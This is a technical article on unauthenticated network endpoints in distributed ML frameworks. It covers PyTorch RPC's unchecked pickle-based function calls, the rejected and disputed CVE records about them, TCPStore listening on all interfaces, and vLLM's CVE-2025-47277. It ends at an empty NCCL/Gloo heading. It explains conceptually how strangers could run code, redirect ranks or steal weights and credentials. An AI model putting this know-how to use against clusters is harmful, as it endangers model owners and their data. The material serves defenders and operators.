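# Unauthenticated RPC and Collective-Communication Endpoints in Distributed Training Frameworks

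## How the machines in a training job talk to each other

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many processors at once, usually in many machines, which exchange data over a network for as long as the job runs. It is used when a single machine can't work through the data and model fast enough. In *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server*, Li, Andersen and colleagues put realistic training sets at one terabyte to one petabyte and the models trained on them at a billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

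The processes in a training job exchange data by listening on network ports, which are numbered addresses where a program accepts connections. PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet, which are frameworks for building and training models, all open such ports. So do NCCL and Gloo, which are libraries that move numbers between processes. By default, these ports accept connections from any process that can reach them, whether or not it belongs to the job. Some of the programs listening on them also run whatever code that process sends. This is harmless if no outsider can reach the port, and much of the disagreement over these systems is about how safe that assumption is.

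### From launch to the first gradient update

To start a small PyTorch job on two machines, each with one GPU (the processor that does most of the arithmetic in training), an engineer runs the same launch command, torchrun, on both. According to PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2026), a job on several machines mainly needs a job id that all of them share and an endpoint, which is the host name and port of one machine that the launchers all connect to. If the engineer gives no port, torchrun uses 29400.

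This meeting, called the rendezvous, is the first phase of any job. According to PyTorch's *Distributed communication package*, each process ends it with access to a shared key-value store, a rank, and the total number of processes. The rank identifies a process within the job and counts up from zero, so this job has a rank 0 and a rank 1. The store is a small server, usually PyTorch's TCPStore, where processes leave addresses and other small pieces of data for each other. The other processes need the address and port of the machine with rank 0 to set up their connections. Initialization blocks until every process has joined, so neither machine starts computing before the other arrives.

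A machine joins by presenting the job id at the right address. The id distinguishes one job from another but does not authenticate the machine. Jobs can still be mixed up by accident. PyTorch's developers warn users who run several jobs on one machine to give each its own port, or two jobs may end up "being merged as a single job". In an elastic job, the number of machines may change during the run. When a new machine joins, torchrun stops all the existing workers and restarts them with new ranks.

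Once the processes have each other's addresses, they open direct connections. Gloo connects every process to every other by default. NCCL, which PyTorch's developers recommend for NVIDIA GPUs, uses fewer connections. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library arranges the ranks in rings and trees, where each rank exchanges data with its neighbours. The arrangement hardly matters when there are only two ranks. Between machines, the data travels over ordinary TCP sockets or InfiniBand, a faster kind of network common in large clusters.

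Now training can start. PyTorch's *Distributed Data Parallel* (2026) sets out the steps for the common case in which every process holds a full copy of the model:

1. Rank 0 sends the state of its model to rank 1, so that both start from identical weights.
2. Each process runs its own batch of examples through its own copy (the forward pass).
3. Each works back from the error to a gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight changed (the backward pass). The two gradients differ because the examples differ.
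4. As the gradients become ready, PyTorch gathers them into groups and runs an all-reduce on each group, which leaves both processes with the mean of the two gradients.
5. Each process hands that mean to its own optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights.

This completes the first update, and the job repeats steps 2 to 5 until training ends. It does not need to send the weights again, because the two copies started identical and stay identical by receiving the same averages. A wrong number in an average therefore affects both copies in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

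### Functions, numbers, or both

The all-reduce in step 4 is a collective operation, in which all ranks take part. Each rank calls the same operation at the same point in its program and receives an array of numbers from the others. The receiver's own code already determines what happens to those numbers.

In a remote procedure call (RPC), one process names a function and its arguments, and another process runs the function and returns the result. In the simplest example in PyTorch's *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019), worker 0 has worker 1 add 3 to an array of ones. RPC suits jobs whose processes have different roles or whose model is split between machines, because these jobs have no common step at which every process could exchange the same kind of array. *PyTorch RPC* (2023) presents running arbitrary user functions remotely as a feature of the framework. A process goes through the same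 rendezvous as before and can receive calls as soon as it has initialized the package. The messages it receives on its RPC port are instructions, which are useful to an attacker because the caller chooses the function.

The parameter server is a third arrangement. Some machines, the servers, hold the model's parameters, and others, the workers, hold the training data. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, each worker *r* computes a gradient *g*ᵣ from its own share of the data and pushes it to the servers. The servers add up the gradients of all *m* workers and take a small step against the sum:

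*w*ₙₑw = *w* − η(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₘ + ∂Ω(*w*))

Here *w* stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate (the step size), and ∂Ω(*w*) for the gradient of a penalty that discourages overly complex models. The workers then pull the new values and begin again. They communicate only with the servers.

A parameter server needs an update rule as well as the numbers it receives, and a framework that lets users write their own rule needs a way to get it onto the server. In MXNet, a worker sends it. Apache MXNet's *MXNet Security Best Practices* describes how the optimizer is sent to the server as a pickle, Python's format for saved objects, and how the server executes the code without validating it.

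Some collective operations also use pickle. Besides the functions that exchange arrays, PyTorch's package has versions that send or broadcast arbitrary Python objects by pickling them, and its developers warn that a malicious pickle can execute code on the receiver. Knowing which of the three styles a port uses therefore gives only a rough idea of what a stranger could do there, because it also matters whether the receiver unpickles any of the incoming data.

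### Why loading a stranger's pickle runs the stranger's code

Programs need a way to turn objects in memory into bytes and back. JSON, a common text format for this, can by default represent only plain data such as numbers, text and lists. Pickle can represent almost any Python object because it includes instructions for rebuilding the object. One such instruction is, in effect, to call a given function with given arguments and use the result as the object. Python's *pickle* explains that the loader imports and calls whatever function is named in the data, and that by default it can be any function.

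A pickle contains a function's name but not its code, so the sender can only name functions that the receiving machine already has. Every Python installation includes functions that run operating-system commands, so a sender can run a command on the receiving machine by putting the name of one of these functions and the command in a pickle. Python's documentation gives a short example of a pickle that runs a harmless shell command when it is loaded.

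The call happens while the pickle is loading, so checking the object's type after loading is too late. By then, whoever supplied the pickle has already run code with all the permissions of the process that loaded it. Loading untrusted JSON does not by itself let the sender run code, because JSON has no such step.

Python's developers suggest ways to reduce the risk of using the format. A program can replace the default loader with one that accepts only a short list of permitted classes and functions, though the list must be chosen carefully. Or the sender can sign the data with HMAC, a kind of checksum that only holders of a shared key can compute, so that the receiver can reject data from anyone without the key. *CWE-502*, part of the Open Source Security Foundation's secure-coding guide, adds that the receiver must verify that nobody has changed the data on the way, even if the sender is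 honest.

### What a protected connection would add

The connection that rank 1 opens to a port on rank 0 shows all four properties at issue.

Authentication verifies a peer's identity. Without it, rank 0 cannot distinguish rank 1 from any other program that connects and identifies itself as rank 1.

Authorization is checking what an identified peer may do. Suppose the team's dashboard connects to rank 0 to read the job's progress. With authentication but no authorization, rank 0 can verify that the peer is the dashboard, but will still run a function for it or let it overwrite an address in the store.

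Encryption hides the content of messages from anyone who captures them in transit. Without it, someone who captures traffic between the two machines can read the gradients. If they are capturing it when the job starts, they can also read the whole model, because rank 0 sends it to rank 1 in step 1.

Integrity means that the receiver detects any change to a message. Without it, an attacker can alter a gradient in transit or, if the message is a pickle, change the function that the receiver will call.

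TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, supplies most of this. Under the current standard for version 1.3, Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the server always proves its identity, but the client does so only optionally. That is reasonable for a website, where a visitor needs to know that the bank's site is genuine and the bank can ask for a password afterwards. On a training port, ordinary TLS would assure a stranger of having reached the genuine rank 0, then provide an encrypted channel to it. Rank 0 can turn the stranger away only with mutual TLS, in which the client also proves its identity. With either form, the application must still handle authorization, because *RFC 9846* leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of the software that runs on top of TLS.

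PyTorch's distributed features have none of these protections by default. *Document CI/CD security philosophy (#128316)*, which contains the project's security policy, states that these features include no authorization protocol, send messages unencrypted, accept connections from anywhere and execute the workload they receive. (The policy evidently uses "authorization" to cover authentication too, since accepting connections from anywhere would otherwise make little sense.) It cites performance as the reason. Apache MXNet's developers similarly report that their framework has no built-in authentication of the machines in a job and sends all traffic in plain text. They assume that every participant is trusted and that nobody can eavesdrop on or tamper with the traffic, and they leave it to users to ensure this.

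### The attacker, and what a training process holds

From here on, we assume the attacker can open a connection to one of the job's ports but has no account on its machines. The attacker might be another user of the same cluster, or someone who has taken over an unrelated computer on the same network. This attacker is much weaker than the one assumed in Rescorla's standard, who has complete control of the network, and cannot read or alter what rank 0 and rank 1 send each other without first gaining a foothold in the job. Encryption alone therefore does little against this attacker, and authentication provides most of the protection.

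An attacker would most obviously want the model's weights. In a job like the one above, every process holds a full copy, so running code in any one of them is enough to steal the model. A worker in a parameter-server job may hold far less, which makes the servers the better target. On one data set, Li and colleagues found that each worker needed an average of 7.8% of the parameters with 100 workers and 0.15% with 10,000.

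The training data is also exposed, or at least the share that the process is reading. An attacker may not need to find it, because according to PyTorch's policy, sensitive data can potentially be recovered from trained weights, especially when a model is overfitted.

Storage credentials may matter more than either. A training process reads data and saves checkpoints, the periodic copies of the model from which a job can resume. PyTorch's developers urge users to save checkpoints because one failure stops all the workers. Where the data and checkpoints sit in shared or cloud storage, the process usually carries a key or token, often in a file or an environment variable that any code running inside the process can read. The key can remain valid after the job ends, and it may also open other projects' files. What else an intruder can reach depends on the process's permissions, so it is worth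 following Apache MXNet's advice never to run a training job as root, the account with full control of the machine.

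## PyTorch RPC and the withdrawn vulnerability CVE-2024-5480

PyTorch's RPC framework, torch.distributed.rpc, lets one process in a training job run functions in another. Three vulnerability records published since 2024 concern it, all because the receiving process runs whatever function the caller names. Several security companies told users to install a patched version. PyTorch's developers consider the behaviour intended, and version 2.6.0, which is newer than any of the supposedly patched versions, still does the same thing.

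### Jobs that don't fit an all-reduce

PyTorch's developers built the RPC framework for jobs that, unlike the two-machine job described earlier, have no common step at which all the processes could run an all-reduce. In one example from *PyTorch RPC*, up to 15 agents learn to play a video game. Each agent repeatedly fetches the current weights of a shared network, plays with them, computes gradients from the results and applies those gradients to the shared network. The agents do this independently, so they have no common step. In another example, a recommendation model includes a table of 20 million embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent things such as a shop's products. When every process held its own copy of the table, the job ran out of memory once each embedding reached 512 numbers. Keeping the table in a separate process, which the others consulted by RPC, left room for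 larger embeddings.

Engineers could also build such jobs on a general-purpose RPC library such as gRPC. PyTorch RPC's developers found that their framework moved tensors (arrays of numbers, such as weights and gradients) up to 12 times faster than gRPC over the same kind of connection, and up to 100 times faster when it could use InfiniBand. It also needed fewer than 10 lines of communication code, compared with about 100 for gRPC. Part of the difference in code length is that a gRPC programmer must declare the structure of the messages in advance and write the server separately. Skipping this step makes PyTorch RPC convenient, but it also removes an obvious place for a server to reject unexpected requests.

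The same developers tried the framework in federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. They ran the test across several Amazon cloud accounts, with institutions such as hospitals and banks in mind. Letting one process run code in another is usually harmless when the whole job has a single owner, but it is riskier for a hospital in a federated job, because the other processes belong to other organizations.

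### One call, step by step

PyTorch offers three ways to make a call. `rpc_sync` waits for the result, `rpc_async` lets the caller carry on and collect the result later, and `remote` leaves the result on the other machine and returns a reference to it. All three take a destination, a function and its arguments, and the function can be any Python callable. In one of the documentation's examples, worker 0 asks worker 1 for the smaller of 1 and 2, using Python's built-in function `min`. The source code shows what happens to that request:

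1. Worker 0 puts the function and its arguments into a PythonUDF (short for "user-defined function"). PyTorch's *internal.py* defines this as a record with three fields, one for the function and two for its positional and named arguments.
2. Worker 0 pickles the record. If the arguments include tensors, it first moves them to a separate table, so that they can travel over a faster channel. The function itself goes only as a name.
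3. Worker 0 sends the message to worker 1, with a label that gives the type of request.
4. Worker 1 unpickles the message. In PyTorch's *unpickled_python_call.cpp*, this happens as soon as the program creates the object that represents the call.
5. Worker 1 calls the function in the first field with the arguments in the other two. It does not check which function it is calling.
6. Worker 1 pickles the result and sends it back, and worker 0 unpickles it.

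Because of step 6, the caller has to trust the receiver too. According to a comment in PyTorch's *python_rpc_handler.h*, the component that runs incoming calls also deserializes the results of outgoing ones. An attacker who controls worker 1 can therefore run code on worker 0 by sending a malicious reply the next time worker 0 calls it.

When a request calls one of PyTorch's own tensor operators, such as addition, or a function in TorchScript (a subset of Python that PyTorch can compile), the receiver looks up the operator or compiled function instead of unpickling a PythonUDF. This offers no protection, because the sender writes the label on each message and the receiver uses that label to decide how to handle the message, as PyTorch's *request_callback_impl.cpp* shows. A job whose own processes send only tensor operators will still unpickle a PythonUDF if one arrives.

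Every process that has initialized the framework is exposed in this way, including those that mostly make calls. The default transport opens a connection between two processes only when they first need one, so each process must keep accepting connections after the job has started.

### Two places where a stranger's code can run

An attacker's code can run at step 4, while worker 1 unpickles the message, or at step 5, when worker 1 calls the function.

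Step 4 carries the danger described earlier for any pickle from an untrusted source, because PyTorch uses Python's standard unpickler. The attack would work even if the message did not contain a valid PythonUDF, because worker 1 would not hit an error until step 5, after the attacker's code had run.

Step 5 would be dangerous with any format, because the framework is designed to run functions that another process chooses. Worker 1 would still run them if they arrived as JSON.

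In early versions, a single Python function carried out both steps. PyTorch's *Split deserialize from _run_function in RPC internal.py* separated them without giving a reason. The separation would make it easy to insert a check between the two, but that check would come too late for step 4.

When the bug-bounty platform Huntr described the problem in 2024, it gave `eval`, a Python built-in that runs text as code, as an example of a function that an attacker could call. Banning `eval` alone would not prevent the attack. If worker 1 refused to call `eval` at step 5, an attacker could name another Python function that can run operating-system commands, or could act at step 4, before the check. If the unpickler refused `eval` instead, the ban would cover both steps, because the function's name in a PythonUDF also passes through the unpickler, but the other functions would still be available.

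Banning the whole module that contains `eval` would also be clumsy, because it would block `min` too and break the example in PyTorch's documentation. A list of permitted functions would be stronger than a list of banned ones, but it would have to apply during unpickling, and each team would need to write its own because jobs mostly call the team's own code.

### Three records of one behaviour

A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Approved organizations issue the records, and an issuer can later reject one of its own. Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10. Three of them concern PyTorch RPC:

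| Record | What it concerns | Published | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5480 | Calling any function (step 5) | 6 June 2024 | 10.0 | Rejected 2 October 2024 |
| CVE-2024-48063 | Unpickling in RemoteModule (step 4) | 29 October 2024 | 9.8 | Disputed |
| CVE-2024-7804 | Unpickling a PythonUDF (step 4) | 20 March 2025 | 9.8 | Rejected 1 April 2025 |

According to Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*, a researcher reported CVE-2024-5480 on 12 April 2024 and received $1,500. Huntr issued the CVE record. Its original text, preserved in the change history of NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the problem to "the lack of restriction on function calls". In the attack Huntr described, a worker sends a harmful PythonUDF to the master node, the machine that starts the training.

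The highest possible score is odd for this attack, because a worker is already part of the job, and in most jobs the same person controls both machines and could run any code on the master anyway. The description makes more sense for a federated job, or for an attacker who has broken into one worker and wants to reach the others. A more serious case, which Huntr's text omits, is a stranger who was never part of the job but can reach one of its ports. The attack also need not go from worker to master, since any process in the job can receive a call.

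Huntr rejected the record on 2 October 2024. The notice states only that the issuer has rejected or withdrawn it.

Less than four weeks later, CVE-2024-48063 appeared. It concerns RemoteModule, a feature that lets one process create part of a model in another and use it through a local handle. Corgea's *CVE-2024-48063* gives it a score of 9.8. The description ends with a note that several parties dispute the record because the behaviour is intended.

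The maintainers of Debian, a Linux distribution that packages PyTorch, are among those who dismiss CVE-2024-48063. Debian's page *CVE-2024-48063* lists every packaged version from 1.7.1 to 2.6.0 as vulnerable and unfixed, but classes the problem as "unimportant". The maintainers call it a non-issue because PyTorch's documentation reserves these features for internal communication. They think the record should probably be withdrawn, as CVE-2024-5480 was, and have contacted MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, but the record has not been withdrawn.

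PyTorch's *Replace Python Pickler with internal RPC pickler for RemoteModule* describes a change, made years earlier, that prevents users from pickling a RemoteModule outside an RPC call. The change guards against mistakes by honest users but does not limit what a stranger can send, because the framework's internal pickler still loads data with Python's standard unpickler.

Huntr reserved CVE-2024-7804 in August 2024, before it rejected the first record. It published CVE-2024-7804 in March 2025, more than five months after that rejection, and rejected it 12 days later (OpenCVE, 2025). GitHub withdrew its own advisory because, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". Huntr had now accepted and then withdrawn a report about each of the two steps.

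On the day of the second rejection, the score in OpenCVE's history fell from 9.8 to 2.6. The 9.8 was for an attack over the network that needs no account or help from a user and can gain full access to the system. The 2.6 was for a difficult attack that requires some existing privileges and an action by a user, and allows only minor changes to data. The lower score is hard to reconcile with the code, since anyone who can get a call through can run any function with the permissions of the training process. But outsiders can do nothing if the port is closed to them, so the severity depends almost entirely on the network, which the people assigning the scores could not see.

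### The search for a patch

Advice available in the summer of 2024 suggested that upgrading PyTorch would fix CVE-2024-5480, but the recommended version differed between sources. Benatto (2024), in *CVE-2024-5480 python-pytorch*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, listed 2.2.2 as the fixed version. *PyTorch < 2.2.2 RCE*, a vulnerability scanner check from the security company Tenable, also treated only versions before 2.2.2 as vulnerable. But Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution in Distributed RPC Framework* (2024) listed 2.2.2 itself as affected. Protect AI advised users to move to a patched version, which its summary did not name, and to permit only known, safe functions. *PyTorch’s torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, stated that patches were available and directed users to 2.2.3 or 2.3.1.

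The other two records add to the confusion. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists CVE-2024-48063 as fixed in 2.5.0 but includes a note that the behaviour is intended. GitLab lists no solution for CVE-2024-7804, which supposedly affected versions up to 2.3.1.

PyTorch 2.6.0, which is later than every version that these advisories name as a fix, still passes incoming data to Python's standard unpickler in *internal.py*. It then calls the function it finds without checking it against any list of allowed functions. Changes since a much older version of the file include better error messages, a way to send compiled models, and a way to register custom picklers, but none of the changes restricts what a caller can run. According to the documentation, last updated in May 2026, RPC still accepts any Python callable.

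AhnLab, Benatto and OSV link to reports of the problem, and OSV also links to PyTorch's security policy, but none of them links to a code change that fixes it. The version numbers probably just reflect when each researcher tested PyTorch. Arghire described 2.3.1 as the latest version in June 2024, and 2.4.1 was current when the report on RemoteModule appeared. If a researcher finds a problem in the newest release, a database may list all versions up to that one as affected, and the next release then appears to contain the fix. OSV's entry fits this explanation well, since 2.5.0 came directly after 2.4.1. The disagreement over 2.2.2 may just be a confusion between "before 2.2.2" and "up to 2.2.2".

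One user described the problem in a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*. Black Duck, a tool that checks software for known vulnerabilities, had flagged PyTorch 2.2.2 as a high security risk in the user's project, which was built on pre-trained models. The warning remained after the user upgraded to 2.4.1.

A PyTorch maintainer replied that the CVE record had been rejected, perhaps because of PyTorch's security policy. The maintainer added that the problem affects only people who use the distributed features, which belong in a trusted environment. Another participant said that anyone in such an environment could use the package without changes. The user relayed this to the scanner team, and the team removed the flag.

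The scanner's report correctly showed that the upgrade had changed nothing, but it probably overstated the risk, because a project that only uses pre-trained models has little reason to start the RPC framework. Nobody in the thread asked whether this project started it, or who else could reach the project's network. A team that used RPC on a shared cluster could have followed the same exchange, removed the same flag and remained exposed.

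Some of the old advice is still online. Benatto's entry still listed 2.2.2 as the fixed version when it was last modified in November 2025. GCVE's *GHSA-7RXH-XQ45-8WR4* (2024), a copy of GitHub's advisory on the first record, has the original description and an update date of 6 June 2024, and does not include the rejection. Anyone who relies on either page may upgrade and believe the problem is fixed, even though the upgrade has made them no safer.

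### How many jobs use RPC

PyTorch opens an RPC port only when a program initializes the RPC framework by calling `init_rpc`. The two-machine job described earlier never does this, because it shares gradients through all-reduce. A scanner that checks only the installed version therefore raises the same alarm for every PyTorch user, including people who train on a single laptop.

There seems to be no public count of jobs that use RPC, but the evidence suggests they are a small minority. RPC's developers wrote in 2023 that data-parallel training, the kind used in the two-machine job, had become widespread because it is straightforward, and that many tools for it had settled on collective operations.

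They still hoped RPC would be used for large language models. In one of their tests, a model with 175 billion parameters was too large for one GPU, so they spread its layers over many. They then split each batch into smaller pieces so that the GPUs could work on different pieces at the same time, which made training nine times as fast as sending the whole batch through at once. The documentation for version 2.8 included a tutorial on this technique. It also said that there would be further work on performance and error handling, and that future releases would address the gaps in GPU support.

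By version 2.9.1, the promises and the tutorial were gone. PyTorch's developers now described the framework as "stable and in maintenance mode", as they still do in the May 2026 documentation. GPU support is still in beta, and the developers discourage combining it with several of the framework's main features, including remote references and the system that computes gradients across machines. Large models are trained almost entirely on GPUs, so following this advice rules out much of what the developers demonstrated in 2023.

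The forum has also had little recent RPC activity. The most recent date in the thread list in PyTorch's *About the distributed-rpc category* (2020) is 7 June 2025, and a copy of the page from April 2026 would have shown anything newer. This is weak evidence, since people may ask questions elsewhere, but it is consistent with the documentation.

CVE-2024-5480 and its successors therefore probably affect few of the jobs running in 2026, and especially few of the largest. The jobs most likely to be affected are those that RPC suited best, such as reinforcement learning with many independent agents, recommendation models with very large tables, and federated learning. Their operators can't count on PyTorch to add a check to the calls, because its developers consider the current behaviour correct and are no longer adding much to the RPC framework.

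## PyTorch's TCPStore and the vLLM flaw CVE-2025-47277

Few PyTorch jobs open an RPC port, but most jobs with more than one process open a port for TCPStore, the small key-value server that the processes use to find each other. By default, TCPStore accepts connections on every network interface, including public ones, even if the engineer gave PyTorch a private address. PyTorch's developers consider this intentional. In vLLM, an open-source program for running large language models, this default could let strangers run code on servers whose operators had specified a private address, and vLLM's developers treated that as a vulnerability.

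### How the ranks use the store

TCPStore keeps values under named keys. In the simplest arrangement of the two-machine job described earlier, rank 0 runs the server, and both ranks connect to it as clients. PyTorch's *TCPStore.cpp*, from version 2.6, and the documentation show how the ranks get from there to a direct connection:

1. Rank 0 starts the server on the port that the engineer chose.
2. Both ranks connect to the server. Each sends a fixed number, which shows that the client uses the store's protocol, and then a short test message that the server sends back.
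3. Each rank adds 1 to a shared counter. Rank 0 reads the counter about every hundredth of a second and continues once it equals the number of ranks, or gives up after a time limit.
4. A rank that others need to reach sets a key whose value holds its address or other connection details.
5. A rank that needs those details asks the server to wait until the key exists, and then gets the value. If the key does not exist yet, the server replies as soon as someone sets it.
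6. The ranks open direct connections to the addresses they have read.

Gradients then travel over the direct connections, not through the store. The server keeps running because the ranks may need it again. Wu's *Introduction to Libuv TCPStore Backend* describes using it for a barrier. A barrier is a point in the program that no rank passes until all have reached it. Each rank adds 1 to a counter, the last to arrive sets a key, and the others wait for that key.

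### What a stranger could do with the keys

The fixed number in step 2 only filters out programs that connect by mistake, expecting some other kind of server. It does not work as a password, because it is the same for every job and anyone can read it in PyTorch's *TCPStoreBackend.hpp*.

PyTorch includes two versions of the store's server, and the older one is in *TCPStoreBackend.cpp*. This server lets any client that has sent the right number read, overwrite or delete any key. It does not record which rank set a key, so it cannot reserve the key for that rank.

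A stranger could read keys to learn the addresses of the job's machines and the ports they listen on. This would mainly help in preparing further attacks, since each port is another possible target.

Overwriting a key can do more damage. If an attacker replaces rank 0's connection details before rank 1 reads them, rank 1 may connect to a machine the attacker controls. If a program on that machine imitates rank 0 well enough, rank 1 will exchange gradients with it. Once rank 1 has read the genuine details, changing the key has no effect until the ranks reconnect, for example after torchrun restarts the workers.

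A stranger could also add 1 to the counter in step 3, so that rank 0 continues before rank 1 has arrived. If a stranger deletes a key, any rank that looks for it times out with an error, which can stop the whole job.

In version 2.6, a client can ask how many keys the store holds but can't ask for their names. This is a weak obstacle, because PyTorch builds many of the names from fixed patterns in its public source code.

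None of these actions runs code on rank 0. The server stores values as plain bytes and returns them unchanged to whoever asks, interpreting only the counters, which it reads as numbers. A malicious pickle in the store is therefore harmless until some program fetches and unpickles it. An operator can't tell from the server's code alone whether that will happen, because it depends on every program that reads from the store, including launchers and libraries built on PyTorch. If the job's processes send each other pickled objects, a stranger who has redirected rank 1 could also send it a malicious one.

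### An address that only the clients use

A machine with two network connections has an interface for each, usually with its own address. When a server program starts, it tells the operating system which of these addresses to accept connections on. This is called binding, and a program can bind to one address or to all of them.

PyTorch's documentation asks for an address that belongs to rank 0 and that all other processes can reach. *TCPStore.cpp* passes this address only to the client connection code. The server starts without it, and the older version of the server listens using only a port number. An engineer could therefore reasonably but wrongly assume from the documentation that rank 0 listens only on the given address.

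A user's machines in *Trouble launching on multiple nodes*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, show why this matters. The user has two machines with one GPU each, connected by Ethernet and InfiniBand. The first machine also has a separate Ethernet connection with a public address. The second has no access to the internet, so the user has to give PyTorch an address on the private side. Suppose the first machine's private address is 10.0.0.5, its public address is 203.0.113.7, and the store uses port 29400:

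| Address on the first machine | Who can reach it | Port 29400 if the store bound only to 10.0.0.5 | Port 29400 with PyTorch's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0.0.5 (private) | The second machine and anything else on the private network | Open | Open |
| 203.0.113.7 (public) | Anyone on the internet, unless a firewall blocks the port | Closed | Open |
| 127.0.0.1 (loopback) | Programs on the first machine itself | Closed | Open |

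The second machine connects to 10.0.0.5 in either case, so the job runs normally and the user sees no sign that the port is also open to the internet. To find out, the user would have to check the listening ports on the first machine or test the public address from outside.

PyTorch also has environment variables that choose the network interface for NCCL and Gloo. Setting them can keep gradients on the private network, but it does not change which interface TCPStore listens on.

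Listening on every interface is probably the default because it is convenient. Inside a container, or behind a router that translates addresses, the address that other machines connect to may not belong to any of the server's own interfaces, and trying to bind to it would fail. A server that listens on every interface avoids this problem.

A program can override the default by binding a socket (its end of a network connection) itself and passing it to the store. Wu gives a short example that confines the store to the local machine. In version 2.6 this works only with the older server; a comment in the code lists support in the newer one as still to be done. PyTorch's developers made the newer server the default in version 2.4 because the older one performs poorly in very large jobs. In a test with 98,304 ranks, the older server timed out while the ranks were still connecting, after more than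 30 minutes in one example. The newer one finished in 100 seconds. Going back to the older server would cause little trouble for a team with two machines but is probably not an option for one with tens of thousands of ranks.

### How vLLM exposed a pickle loader

vLLM runs finished models for users and does not train them, but it can spread a model over several machines, and it uses PyTorch's distributed features to do so. While a language model works through a text, it saves intermediate results in a KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again for every new word. (KV stands for "key-value", but these keys have nothing to do with the ones in TCPStore.) PyNcclPipe is a vLLM component that copies the cache from one machine to another.

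According to MITRE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), the cache, which consists of arrays of numbers, travels between GPUs, while small control messages travel separately between CPUs. These messages were Python objects that the processes exchanged through a TCPStore. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* reports that vLLM passed received messages straight to Python's standard pickle loader. An attacker who could reach the store could therefore pose as the other machine, leave a malicious pickle, and have the receiver run code when it loaded the message.

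vLLM's developers knew that this interface was not safe for a public network. They gave operators an option, `--kv-ip`, to set the address for cache transfers, and intended it to keep the interface private. But vLLM gave the address to TCPStore, which used it only for clients. An operator who entered a private address on a machine that also had a public one ended up in the position of the forum user above, except that this time a program was unpickling what strangers left in the store.

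vLLM's current documentation lists 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, as the default for this option. If the affected versions had the same default, an operator who kept it could have assumed that other machines could not connect.

The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, but only in installations that used PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine, the older of vLLM's two core designs. Three parties reported it independently, including Tencent's Zhuque Lab, so it was probably not very hard to find. When the CVE record appeared on 20 May 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, noted no exploitation. It also judged that attackers could automate an attack and would gain total control if it succeeded.

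Someone also reported the binding behaviour privately to PyTorch, whose developers, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), decided that it was intentional. The CVE record therefore names vLLM and not PyTorch. Unlike the two records about PyTorch RPC, it has not been rejected, because vLLM's developers agreed that their software did not behave as they had intended. The fix in vLLM does not protect other programs that give TCPStore a private address and rely on it to prevent outsiders from connecting. Those programs have the same problem until their own developers fix it.

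### Why Red Hat scored it lower

The CVE record gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat, a software company whose products include vLLM, gives it 7.5 in *CVE-2025-47277*. That score counts as High on the standard scale, but Red Hat sets its ratings separately from the scores and rates the flaw Moderate.

The two scores differ only in how hard the flaw is to reach. The CVE record's score is based on an easy attack from anywhere on the network, while Red Hat's is based on a difficult attack by someone on the same or a neighbouring network.

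Red Hat gives several reasons. Its own products place vLLM's machines on an isolated network by default, although customers can change this. According to vLLM's documentation, the interface belongs on a secured internal network. An attacker needs direct access to a "misconfigured or poorly segmented system" where the service is bound to a public interface. And few installations use PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine.

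The point about isolated networks is sound. Few installations are affected, so most vLLM users have good reason not to worry, but the flaw is just as severe for operators with the affected configuration.

Red Hat's argument about misconfiguration is weaker. Before the fix, the service listened on every interface, whatever address the operator entered, so an operator could use `--kv-ip` as vLLM's developers intended and still expose the port. The documentation also asked for an isolated network, and a firewall would have protected the port, but an operator who had already entered a private address had less reason to check for a firewall. A score of 9.8 seems more accurate for a machine with an unfiltered public address, while even 7.5 may be too high for one on a properly isolated network.

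### What version 0.8.5 changed

From version 0.8.5, vLLM makes the store bind to the interface that the operator configured, so the public address in the table above is now closed. vLLM's developers probably did this by binding a socket first and passing it to the store, as Wu's example does. MITRE calls the change a workaround because PyTorch's default stayed the same.

The fix seems to have left the pickle step in place. OSV lists one change, restricting the socket to the private interface, and neither MITRE nor GitLab mentions a change to how vLLM loads messages. If vLLM still loads them with pickle, anyone who can reach the private address could still run code on the receiving machine.

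Binding to a private interface blocks connections from the internet but not from other users of the same cluster, who may well be on the same private network. To stop both, vLLM's developers would have had to check who was connecting or stop unpickling the messages. Dropping pickle was probably feasible, because the messages in the advisory described the array about to arrive, and a plain format such as JSON should be able to hold that description.

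### The default in 2026, and vLLM on a single machine

PyTorch's default has probably not changed since. The PyTorch (2026) summary of version 2.15, released on 28 October 2026, highlights a rewritten NCCL backend and broader hardware support, but no change to the store. *Security*, in vLLM's 2026 documentation, still describes listening on all interfaces as the default and as "known and intentional behavior" by PyTorch's team.

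The warning in the same documentation also covers people who run vLLM on one machine. vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features even then, and if it sets them up over TCP, PyTorch creates a TCPStore that listens on every interface by default. Someone who tries out a model on an office workstation may therefore open a port to the whole office network without having set up any distributed computing. A colleague could then read and change keys in the store, but could run code on the workstation only if a program there unpickles data from the store.

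vLLM's developers recommend a firewall that blocks all incoming connections except those to the port where vLLM takes requests from users. They also advise operators to set `VLLM_HOST_IP`, the address on which vLLM's processes communicate, to a specific value. Of the two, the firewall is the safer protection, because it does not depend on how each component treats the address it receives. It may not stop connections that begin on the machine itself, which is one reason vLLM's developers also warn about tools that run code written by a model.

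## NCCL and Gloo: joining, reading and altering collective operations

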